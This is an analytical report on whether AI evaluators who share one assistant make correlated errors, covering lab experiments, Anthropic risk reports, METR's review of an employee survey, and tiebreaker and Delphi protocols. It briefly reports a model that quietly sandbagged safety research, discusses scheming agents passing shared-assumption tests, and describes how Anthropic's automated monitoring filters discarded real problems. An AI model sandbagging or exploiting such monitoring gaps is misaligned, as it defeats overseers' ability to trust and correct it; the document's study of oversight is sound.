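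In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. This helped people with access to the AI a little, raising their share of correct answers from 10% to 17% in one experiment, 11% to 16% in another and 7% to 14% in the third. When people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it slightly less often. They still did much worse than people without access to the AI.

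A decision-maker loses information when reviewers stop saying "I don't know". In one of the experiments that offered money to only some participants, unpaid people without the AI declined to answer 32% of the questions and were right on 28%, so about 41% of the answers they gave were correct. Only about 11% of the answers given by unpaid people with the AI were correct. If most of a laboratory's nine reviewers decline to judge a log, the laboratory learns that the log needs a closer look, but it may stop investigating if all nine answer confidently.

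Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure error correlation, and they might not have found much of it with these six questions alone. If everyone is wrong almost all the time, two people will nearly always be wrong together by chance. The correlation would show up if the researchers mixed these questions with ones that the AI answered well. Suppose people with the AI were right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 9% of the time on the other half. Even if their errors were otherwise independent, they would have a correlation of about 0.66.

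The same AI can also give people different wrong answers when a question has more than two possible answers. In four of the experiments, people with the AI saw one of three different recorded answers to each question. For the animal on the bow of the pirates' ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the three answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. Three people who had each seen a different answer would have realised, if they compared notes, that at least two of the answers were wrong. When the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe", wrong advice can't vary in this way.

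The film questions were an extreme test because the researchers chose ones the AI had failed, and participants had no film to check. The conditions differed from those of the lung-scan experiments in too many ways to attribute the opposite results to any one difference, but the ability to check advice against evidence is an obvious candidate. Alignment reviewers could lack that ability when an assistant has condensed thousands of logs, or when the right interpretation of a log is in dispute.

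### Why similar text is weak evidence of similar error

A larger body of research measures whether people who use AI produce more similar work. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 19 studies comparing people who created things with AI to people who worked without it. They found that AI use slightly increased similarity, with a stronger effect when the task asked for ideas within a defined subject than when it was very open-ended. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted result would be more similar to other people's work than about 63% of unassisted results are.

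An earlier review, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a larger effect, a reduction of about 0.86 standard deviations in the diversity of ideas, but that figure came from only four studies. The newer estimate is based on more evidence and is probably more reliable. Some of the studies it covers compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, and these also showed a small effect.

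Researchers often measure similarity by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the distance between the lists (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). This method suits stories or ideas about public transport, which have no correct answer, but it can't show whether people are making the same mistakes because it doesn't compare the texts with a correct answer. Two safety reports drafted with the same assistant might share most of their wording but reach opposite verdicts. Reports written in very different styles might still overlook the same rewritten test.

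Pairs of evaluators can agree equally often but differ in how correlated their errors are. By the same rough calculation as before, two trainees who never saw the AI's output agreed on about 72% of the lung scans, as did two trainees who had it in both phases. The error correlation was 0.36 without the AI and 0.08 with it.

The research on creative work shows that a common tool can affect many users in the same direction. This matters when evaluators decide what to look for. If nine reviewers ask one assistant how a model might be dangerous and receive nearly the same list, all nine may fail to test for a danger that the list omits. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* describes an opinion paper that goes further, arguing that standardised expression and reasoning could reduce people's collective wisdom. The meta-analysis didn't test that claim.

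### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People might also gradually absorb an AI system's opinions without asking for them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot platform and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some users to a version that quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally over the next eight weeks. Other users had a neutral chatbot throughout, and some of these then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

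The covert version shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation's effect corresponds to about 21 percentage points and the covert version's to about 1, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users assigned to the covert version never encountered it. That is only part of the explanation, because the covert arguments moved even the people who received them by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose conversations offered more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a conversation about the subject.

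The experiment tested whether a chatbot could influence people's political opinions, not whether it made those opinions more alike. The chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an AI system pushed everyone the same way. It also can't measure errors, because questions of political opinion have no correct answer. Still, the result makes it less likely that incidental remarks from a shared assistant would noticeably change evaluators' views on alignment.

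The slight effect of covert persuasion is a poor guide to the effect of advice that evaluators request. A reviewer who asks an assistant whether a log shows deception has chosen the subject and wants an answer, and may ask such questions hundreds of times a week. In this respect, the exchange is closer to the open conversation, although the assistant may have no instructions to persuade.

### When shared use makes errors more or less alike

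*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a proposal for modelling organisations of people and AI agents, lists factors that determine whether advice helps a group: how capable each party is, how their errors are related, how much people rely on the advice, and how the group combines its judgments. How correlated the errors are depends largely on which cases the advice improves.

The table shows why by adding three hypothetical assistants to the earlier example, in which half the logs are easy and half are obscure. Errors are still independent within each half.

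| Assistant | Easy logs right | Obscure logs right | One reviewer right overall | Error correlation | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.19 | 75% |
| Helps with obscure logs | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.02 | 99% |
| Helps with easy logs | 98% | 50% | 74% | 0.30 | 75% |
| Helps with easy logs, misleads on obscure ones | 98% | 44% | 71% | 0.35 | 68% |

An assistant makes errors less alike when it helps most on the cases that people tend to get wrong together. This probably happened with the lung scans, where the AI corrected a common tendency to mistake benign nodules for cancer. An assistant that helps only with easy cases makes errors more alike, because nearly all the remaining mistakes fall on the same hard cases. This hardly changes the panel's accuracy, since a majority of nine already got almost all the easy logs right. The panel becomes less accurate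 when the assistant also leads people to accept wrong answers on the hard cases, as the AI did with the film questions.

An assistant's row in the table can depend on how reviewers rely on it. If reviewers can check an answer against the log, and have the time and incentive to, they may reject much of the bad advice on obscure logs and keep the good advice. If they can't check it, their accuracy on each log will follow the assistant's, so if the assistant is weak on obscure logs, the whole panel will be too.

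A laboratory can't tell which row applies from an assistant's average accuracy or from a single reviewer's improvement, since a single reviewer does better with all three assistants. The laboratory would need to know how the assistant performs on the logs that unaided reviewers tend to misjudge together, and how often reviewers accept its wrong answers about those logs.

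## How exposed are the people who evaluate AI systems?

At Anthropic, the employees who assess Claude and those who build it both use it in their work. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. The respondents came from across the company, so the figure isn't specific to people who evaluate models. But usage data show that the alignment and safety teams also used Claude, for example to visualize their data.

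People can use a model often without adopting its judgments. More than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. In interviews, engineers generally said they kept design decisions and high-level thinking to themselves and preferred to hand over tasks whose results they could easily check. The trainees who read lung scans could also check the AI's advice, and their errors became less alike.

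More worryingly, Anthropic's employees also said Claude had become the first place they took questions that they used to ask colleagues. Researchers who all ask Claude how to interpret a result will probably hear fewer views than if they each asked a different colleague. Some employees also feared losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", meaning that only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

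### From writing code to selecting evidence

Anthropic's use of Claude has grown since then. In June 2026 the company said that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The share passed 90% in September, according to the company's stock-market filing, which Amplifying's *Claude Code* summarises. These figures measure code rather than judgment. An evaluator can use AI-written code and still interpret the results alone. The figures matter mainly because evaluations run on code, and a mistake in a shared analysis tool affects everyone who uses it.

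Claude also helps determine which evidence people see. The blogger thezvi (2026) describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* how Anthropic monitored its models' internal work in mid-2026. Two Claude models read samples of the activity, and further automated steps filter out false alarms and summarise what remains. Researchers then read about 50 of the most concerning records each week. The later filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. If those losses follow a pattern, every researcher who reads the 50 records will miss the same kinds of problems, even if they all read separately.

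Anthropic used a similar procedure after discovering that a wrongly applied setting had switched off its biological-weapons filters for contractors' conversations, affecting about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the system. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

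No team could have read all 133 million exchanges, so using a model to search them was reasonable. But having more people read the 62 transcripts Sonnet 5 flagged could only have revealed false alarms, not any harmful conversations it had missed.

Outside evaluators use the same systems for at least some of their work, as METR did when it analysed data at Anthropic. An analyst makes many small choices, such as which incomplete logs to exclude, and an AI system may suggest the same choice to everyone. In a post about coding agents in the social sciences, Anthropic warned that an AI system's "distinctive analytical choices" could influence what people collectively believe.

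### Ten papers that share an assumption

People who approve a model usually have to combine many pieces of research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these people could become badly overconfident even if every piece is correct up to its stated uncertainty. They give the example of ten papers, each providing evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers are independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But they may all assume the same theory of how models behave, in which case all ten fail if the theory is wrong.

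The paper doesn't quantify this effect, but a simple calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose there is initially a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Each of ten papers reports a test that, if the shared theory is right, an innocent agent always passes and a scheming agent passes half the time. The agent passes all ten tests. If the theory is certainly right, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

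Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about 2.5%, or 100 times higher than before. Ninety more papers that relied on the same theory would reduce that chance only to 2.4%, so a single paper that tested the theory would be more useful than any number of them.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlated uncertainty. AI agents that do research may share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. Human reviewers share biases, and research papers share methods and concepts. These sources can reinforce one another. For example, if a model helped write the ten papers and reviewers used a closely related model to check them, the same mistaken theory could affect both the research and the review.

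Training may also concentrate errors where reviewers are weakest. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice but not the ones they overlook. Imagine 100 errors in a body of research. Half are obvious, and each reviewer catches them 90% of the time. The other half are subtle, and each reviewer catches them 10% of the time. One reviewer would find about 50 errors, and two reviewers would both miss about 41. If training removed nine-tenths of the obvious errors, one reviewer would find only about 10. The research would look much cleaner, but two reviewers would still both miss about 41 errors.

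Some of the dependencies would not be visible in advance. Two papers that use the same technique are obviously connected, but groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that treated this as impossible would become unreliable at once.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers might discover the error only after a laboratory had deployed a dangerous model.

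Their argument is about what could happen, and they don't measure how correlated researchers' errors are. They also accept that human researchers share methods and biases. Their case is strongest where nobody can check the conclusion directly and many papers rely on one untested assumption, and weaker where a single experiment can settle the question.

### Reviewers who defer when they don't know

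Reviewers who don't know enough to judge an AI's answer may simply accept it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people who checked answers from an AI system that they knew was usually, but not always, right. In one, people became more confident in the system's answers after researching the question online, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging results and concluded that the human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

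This kind of deference affects a panel more than one person. Suppose nine reviewers each know the answer in some share of cases, independently of one another, and otherwise adopt the answer of an assistant that is right 85% of the time.

| Cases in which each reviewer knows the answer | One reviewer is right | The majority of nine is right | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95.5% | 98.5% | 0.27 |
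| 50% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 0.46 |
| 40% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 0.56 |

In this example, a reviewer is wrong only when the assistant is wrong and the reviewer doesn't know the answer. When the assistant is wrong, the majority corrects it only if at least five of the nine reviewers know the answer. If each reviewer knows the answer less than half the time, the panel is less accurate than any single reviewer.

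Without the assistant, a reviewer who knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest would be right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples. The assistant therefore raises each reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 91% but lowers the panel's from 90.1% to 89.0%.

The reviewers could avoid this loss by reporting whether they knew the answer or had accepted the assistant's. A count of nine votes doesn't include that information, but if even one reviewer credibly reported knowing that the assistant was wrong, the laboratory would have a reason to investigate.

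### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contains the clearest example of a safety conclusion that relied heavily on the opinions of a model's users. The company wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, especially in AI, which could speed up progress dangerously. It had previously used tests to rule this out, but the tests were becoming less useful. Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The designer of the tests had set that threshold by judgment.

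Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the survey of 16 technical employees mentioned earlier. It asked them whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding tools. The company reported that none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low.

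METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. METR grades each objection by how much it matters. "Significant" means that an objection creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without overturning the main conclusion. The last column below, which is not METR's, shows which problems could have led several employees to make the same error.

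| METR's objection to the survey | METR's grade | Could it push several answers the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest probability on offer was "<50%", which could mean anything from 0% to 50% | Significant | No, but it could hide serious doubts |
| People are poor at judging AI's effect on their work, especially the limits of models they have barely used | Significant | Yes |
| The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule out the capability | Minor | Yes, towards lower risk |
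| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor | Yes, towards lower risk |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | No |

METR did not cite use of the same AI system as a reason. One of its concerns was that some respondents might have spent too little time with the model to know what it could do, which is nearly the opposite problem. Still, three of METR's objections describe shared causes of error, which a larger sample wouldn't have removed.

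The follow-up shows how this can happen. Anthropic contacted the five employees who had originally given an answer other than "unlikely" and reported that they had either been considering a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But people can misunderstand a question in either direction. If two employees had wrongly implied that the model was capable and two had wrongly implied that it wasn't, this procedure would have corrected only the first two.

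According to METR, Anthropic also made a counting error by treating a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five employees never directly answered the question, so the correct result after the follow-up was that fifteen people considered the replacement unlikely and one hadn't said. METR graded the error as significant in its original review but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

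How much fifteen matching answers are worth depends on whether the employees judge independently. Suppose each employee would answer "unlikely" 90% of the time if the model couldn't do the job and 50% of the time if it could. One such answer multiplies the odds that the model can't do the job by 1.8. Fifteen independent answers multiply those odds by 1.8 to the fifteenth power, or about 6,700. But if the fifteen employees would always answer alike, all their answers together multiply the odds by only 1.8.

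On the same assumptions, the eleven-to-five split before the follow-up would have favoured the capability by about 5 to 1. Different percentages could reverse that result, but the example shows that the conversations with five people may have mattered more than the sample size. METR's survey of AI use at work covered 349 researchers, engineers and managers, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. A sample that large can still give misleading support if the wording pushes everyone in one direction.

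METR had two further significant objections to the wider argument. Anthropic had used AI research as an early sign of what models could do in other fields, without showing that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. It had also considered only full automation, although progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI systems carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

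METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The survey's conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic's report didn't establish it. METR's evidence was more valuable than another set of similar opinions would have been, because it didn't depend on the survey's wording or on what Anthropic's staff believed.

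### How 16 developers misjudged AI

METR doubted the employees' answers partly because of a randomised trial it had run in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

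People who hadn't taken part made the same mistake. Experts in economics predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. The developers' error therefore can't have come only from using AI on the tasks. Forecasters and developers may have shared an expectation that AI would help. Further discussion among them might not have corrected it, but measuring the time in the trial did.

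Anthropic responded that its own employees chose not to give Claude tasks like the ones that seemed to slow those developers, such as work on large, familiar projects. This may explain well why its staff did better, but their productivity figures are self-reported, so the error METR found can't be ruled out. The trial also used tools from early 2025, and METR later struggled to find developers willing to work without AI. The trial's results don't show how much current tools speed people up or slow them down.

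The developers overestimated how much AI helped them, which complicates METR's criticism of the survey. If Anthropic's employees had the same tendency, they would have exaggerated what Opus 4.6 could do, and their belief that it couldn't replace a researcher would be more reassuring. But the survey's wording and follow-up could have pushed them towards answers that implied lower risk. Nobody knows whether these effects cancelled out. Saving time on a task is also different from replacing a colleague, so people may misjudge the two in different ways.

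### What changed in August

Anthropic expressed less confidence in its August 2026 risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company explained that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". It raised its rating of the risk from automated research from very low in February to low. thezvi reports that a substantial number of its engineers now thought AI might fully replace junior employees within several months.

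Anthropic also introduced CoBench, a test built from problems that came up in the company's own work and that its staff had already solved. The model has to identify the underlying cause of each problem. Anthropic left out the problems that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. On the rest, Mythos Preview succeeded 54.8% of the time and a newer internal model, Model 2, succeeded 62.8% of the time. Anthropic estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

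The answers to CoBench are already known, which addresses a weakness of the survey. If every employee underestimated Model 2, a high score could reveal their mistake. But the 85% threshold is still a judgment, as the 0.6 threshold was in February. The test also covers only diagnosis, so someone has to decide how well a high score predicts performance in the rest of a researcher's job.

The August report also included a review by Claude. According to thezvi, Claude warned that Anthropic's alignment tests might become less informative because the company knew in advance what it would measure. Like Claude Mythos 5's review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, this review criticised Anthropic's work, but it doesn't show which problems Claude missed.

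### When a benchmark decides

Some alignment research depends much less on reviewers' opinions. In April 2026, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an open-ended safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share their findings. The Next Web reports that the agents recovered 97% of a performance gap after a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week.

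The gap comes from experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's imperfect answers. It is the difference between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct answers. If these are 60% and 80%, recovering 23% of the gap means reaching 64.6%, and recovering 97% means reaching 79.4%. Anyone can check which result is higher without forming an opinion about the agents' reasoning.

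The nine agents were all Claude and read one another's findings, so they were far from independent. This matters less when agents search for a solution than when they vote on whether something is safe. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of finding a good method. If their chances are independent, at least one will succeed 87% of the time. If they always succeed or fail together, that drops to 20%. Dependence makes success less likely, but a low score shows when all nine have failed. By contrast, when nine reviewers all wrongly call a model safe, their agreement makes the verdict look correct.

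A benchmark gives this protection only if it measures the right thing. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure affects all the research that uses it, and that AI agents may eventually design the measures themselves. If a high score doesn't indicate that a method will work on more capable models, nine agents can all improve the score without making progress on the real problem. People still have to judge whether the benchmark is relevant, and they may ask the same assistant for help.

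A model can also score low on a benchmark because it performs below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Everyone who relied on that model would share this weakness.

### Measuring alignment researchers' errors

Neither Bowkis and colleagues' paper nor METR's review measures how often alignment researchers make mistakes on the same cases, and neither do the exposure figures. If two evaluators use Claude for 60% of their work, their errors may be highly correlated, weakly correlated or uncorrelated, depending on which questions they ask and how they check the answers.

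An experiment would need questions with known answers, as the lung-scan study had. For testing AI agents, Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing such questions from research projects whose results appeared after the AI system's training data ended. This method would also work here. Participants could read each project's plan and early evidence, then predict what the researchers found.

About 100 projects would be enough to detect a large correlation between two people's errors but not a small one, since unrelated errors could easily show a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 by chance. Averaging over many pairs of people who judged the same projects would help, but less than if each pair judged different ones.

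Such an experiment would still leave out judgments that can't be checked against a known result, such as whether a new model has a hidden goal. Evaluators who make independent errors when predicting experimental results might still make the same error about what those results mean for safety.

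## Does it help to judge before seeing the AI's answer?

The easiest way to protect reviewers' independence is to have each of them write down a verdict before consulting the AI or their colleagues. Each of our nine reviewers would read a log, record whether it shows a problem, how sure they are and why, and lock the answer before opening the assistant. This takes a few extra minutes per log and needs no new staff, and the recorded reasons help the laboratory see whether people who agree have relied on the same evidence. Estimize's "blind" system similarly made forecasters commit to a forecast before they saw anyone else's.

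The evidence mostly favours having the laboratory count reviewers' locked verdicts as they stand, rather than letting reviewers revise them after they see the AI's answer.

### A human, an AI system and a tiebreaker

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure that never shows people the AI's answer. A person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer is final, and if they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

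Suppose people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time and all their errors are independent, as in the earlier example of a shared adviser. The procedure reaches the right answer if at least two of the three judges would be right:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.0735
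- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.1785

These add up to 84.7%. The first person and the AI disagree in 36% of cases, so the average case takes 1.36 people. In the earlier example, a single reviewer who adopted this AI's answer 60% of the time was right in 79% of cases, and a panel needed three such reviewers to reach 84.5%. The AI alone would do slightly better than the procedure, at 85%, but no person would have approved the decision.

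Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten datasets collected by other researchers, containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. They paired people who had judged the same case without AI, worked out what the procedure would have decided, and compared this with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall and by 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. It needed a tiebreaker in 20% to 49% of cases.

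Even when the AI's advice came with an explanation, the procedure was more accurate than people given that advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The three worse results all came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on this task, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

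The tiebreaker's skill makes a large difference. With a tiebreaker from the most accurate third of participants, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better than with AI advice, and even the most accurate people did 5.6 points better. With a tiebreaker from the least accurate third, people did 1 to 3 points worse than with AI advice. A laboratory could therefore save its most experienced reviewers for the disagreements.

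The AI can also be more useful than another person. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues found that the procedure was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. They cite research showing that people's decisions tend to correlate more with other people's than with an AI system's.

### When the AI is wrong

The gain in accuracy comes entirely from cases where the AI is right. When the AI is wrong, people who have seen its advice are more accurate than the tiebreaker procedure. Berger and colleagues show why by examining cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

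| Type of disagreement | Share of all cases | Tiebreaker chooses the right answer | Advised person ends with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| The AI is wrong | 13% | 47% | 80% |

In 100 cases, the tiebreaker would settle about 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly, compared with 17 or 18 for advised people. People who had already formed a view tended to keep it whatever the AI answered. As a result, they missed many correct answers, but they were misled less often when the AI was wrong.

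Tiebreakers were 71% accurate in one kind of disagreement and 47% accurate in the other, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and AI systems. If people's errors had been independent of the AI's, the two figures would have been about equal. Judging before seeing the AI's answer prevents that answer from influencing people, but an ambiguous image can still mislead both them and the AI.

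Some of these shared mistakes never reach a tiebreaker. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in only 13%. In roughly 10% of cases, the person and the AI agreed on the wrong answer and the procedure accepted it, which is about 15% of the cases in which they agreed.

The 80% figure needs some care because in five of the studies, the advised people had already judged the same cases without AI, so it partly describes people defending their own earlier answers. In the other studies, Berger and colleagues had to infer the figure by comparing groups. The tiebreakers also didn't know they were breaking a tie. A reviewer who knew that a colleague and an AI system had disagreed might read the log more closely or try to guess which answer was the AI's.

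### Rare but serious mistakes

All mistakes count equally in the 4.45-point gain, but passing a dangerous log as harmless is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. If the AI misses a danger that the first reviewer notices, and tiebreakers behave as they did in these studies, they will side with the AI slightly more than half the time. In those cases, the laboratory will dismiss a correct warning.

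It can avoid this by investigating every disagreement instead of putting it to a vote. A log would then pass only if a person and the AI, judging separately, both called it harmless. Suppose 50 of 1,000 logs are harmful, and people and the AI are as accurate as in the calculation above. The tiebreaker procedure would pass about 8 harmful logs and flag about 145 harmless ones. Requiring both the person and the AI to call a log harmless would let only about 2 harmful logs pass, but staff would have to re-examine about 385 harmless ones.

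Those figures assume independent errors. If people were right only half the time on logs that the AI gets wrong, nearly 4 harmful logs would pass under the stricter rule. A developer could reduce this number by setting the AI to flag logs more readily, but this would cause more false alarms. Berger and colleagues point out that it's easier to adjust this balance in a machine than in a person.

### Experiments with answering first

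A laboratory may still want reviewers to see the AI's answer eventually, because a good assistant will correct some of their mistakes. Several experiments have tested whether people use advice better if they have to think about the case first.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

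When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and picked the right ingredient 8% of the time. With the three slower designs combined, the figures were 48% and 27%. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs removed only part of the harm. Across all questions, people using the slower designs were no more accurate than those who saw the suggestion immediately. The researchers found no significant differences among the three designs, so the study supports slowing people down but doesn't show that answering first is the best way to do it.

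Newer tests with doctors have produced conflicting results on whether the order matters. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, asked physicians to think aloud while they made diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They also examined the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Physicians without AI were the least accurate.

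By contrast, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no significant overall difference between judging before and after seeing the AI's answer. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They averaged 85% when the AI went first, 82% when they went first, and 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians did significantly better when the AI went first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group that used it, so following it was unlikely to lower clinicians' scores much.

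The same trial revealed a problem with showing the AI a person's verdict. Clinicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The output sometimes reflected the clinician's answers even though the AI was instructed to disregard them. A reviewer who has locked a verdict should therefore give the assistant only the log, because otherwise the assistant may repeat the reviewer's opinion and the laboratory will count one judgment twice.

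The best order also depends on how good the AI is. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports two experiments in which early advice generally improved teams' decisions because they adopted it more readily. Early advice also made the teams put less effort into understanding the problem together, and it made their decisions worse when the algorithm was poor.

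### Why the first verdict should be kept

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) show that the benefit of answering first can disappear quickly. They asked 150 people in Spain to read witness testimony about three defendants and rate each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI's assessment matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. About half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's assessment, and the rest judged it afterwards.

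In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing the AI's mistake. But when the people who had judged first then saw the mistaken assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% of them gave the right answer. At the same step, 34.2% of those who saw the AI first were right, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong assessment outright, but another 67 settled on "medium".

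Judging first also made people less accurate when the AI was right. In the two cases where it was, 35.1% of those who judged first got both right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

The table uses figures from Agudo and colleagues, who didn't study panels, to estimate roughly how nine people would do. It assumes that the first two cases were equally hard, that people's answers to those cases were unrelated, and that people judging the same case made independent errors.

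| When people gave their own judgment | One person right when the AI is right | One person right when the AI is wrong | One person right overall | Majority of nine right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's assessment | 59% | 66% | 62% | 76% |
| After seeing it | 79% | 37% | 65% | 72% |

Seeing the AI's assessment first makes each person slightly more accurate but the panel less accurate, as it did with the nine reviewers and their shared adviser. This estimate depends heavily on the AI being wrong in a third of cases. With a more accurate AI, the panel could do better by seeing its assessment first.

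A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used less ambiguous testimony and a scale from 0 to 100. When the testimony suggested innocence but the AI assessed the defendant as probably guilty, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 18 among people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment and 28 among people who saw it first. Most people in both groups probably still leaned towards innocence, so clear evidence seems to limit the harm from seeing the AI's assessment first. Many logs in a safety review will be less clear than this testimony.

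### Private estimates before discussion

Reviewers can also influence one another, and researchers had developed ways to limit this long before AI assistants existed. Norman Dalkey, Olaf Helmer and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, created the Delphi method in the 1950s. In its classic form, the experts never meet. Each answers a questionnaire privately and gives reasons, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary. The experts then revise their answers, usually over several rounds. The anonymity keeps a senior expert's view from carrying extra weight and lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

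Later protocols combine private estimates with discussion. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts make private estimates, discuss them and then privately revise them, and the coordinator averages the revised estimates. The Sheffield method also starts with private judgments, but the group ends by agreeing on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. IDEA probably suits a panel of safety reviewers better, because a reviewer who is still unconvinced can record a different answer.

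In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than the average estimate of people who had no contact with one another. They were less accurate in two studies and about equally accurate in two. This suggests that exchanging estimates and reasons often helps, but a Delphi panel's estimates can converge without becoming more accurate, as the students' estimates did in Lorenz's experiment.

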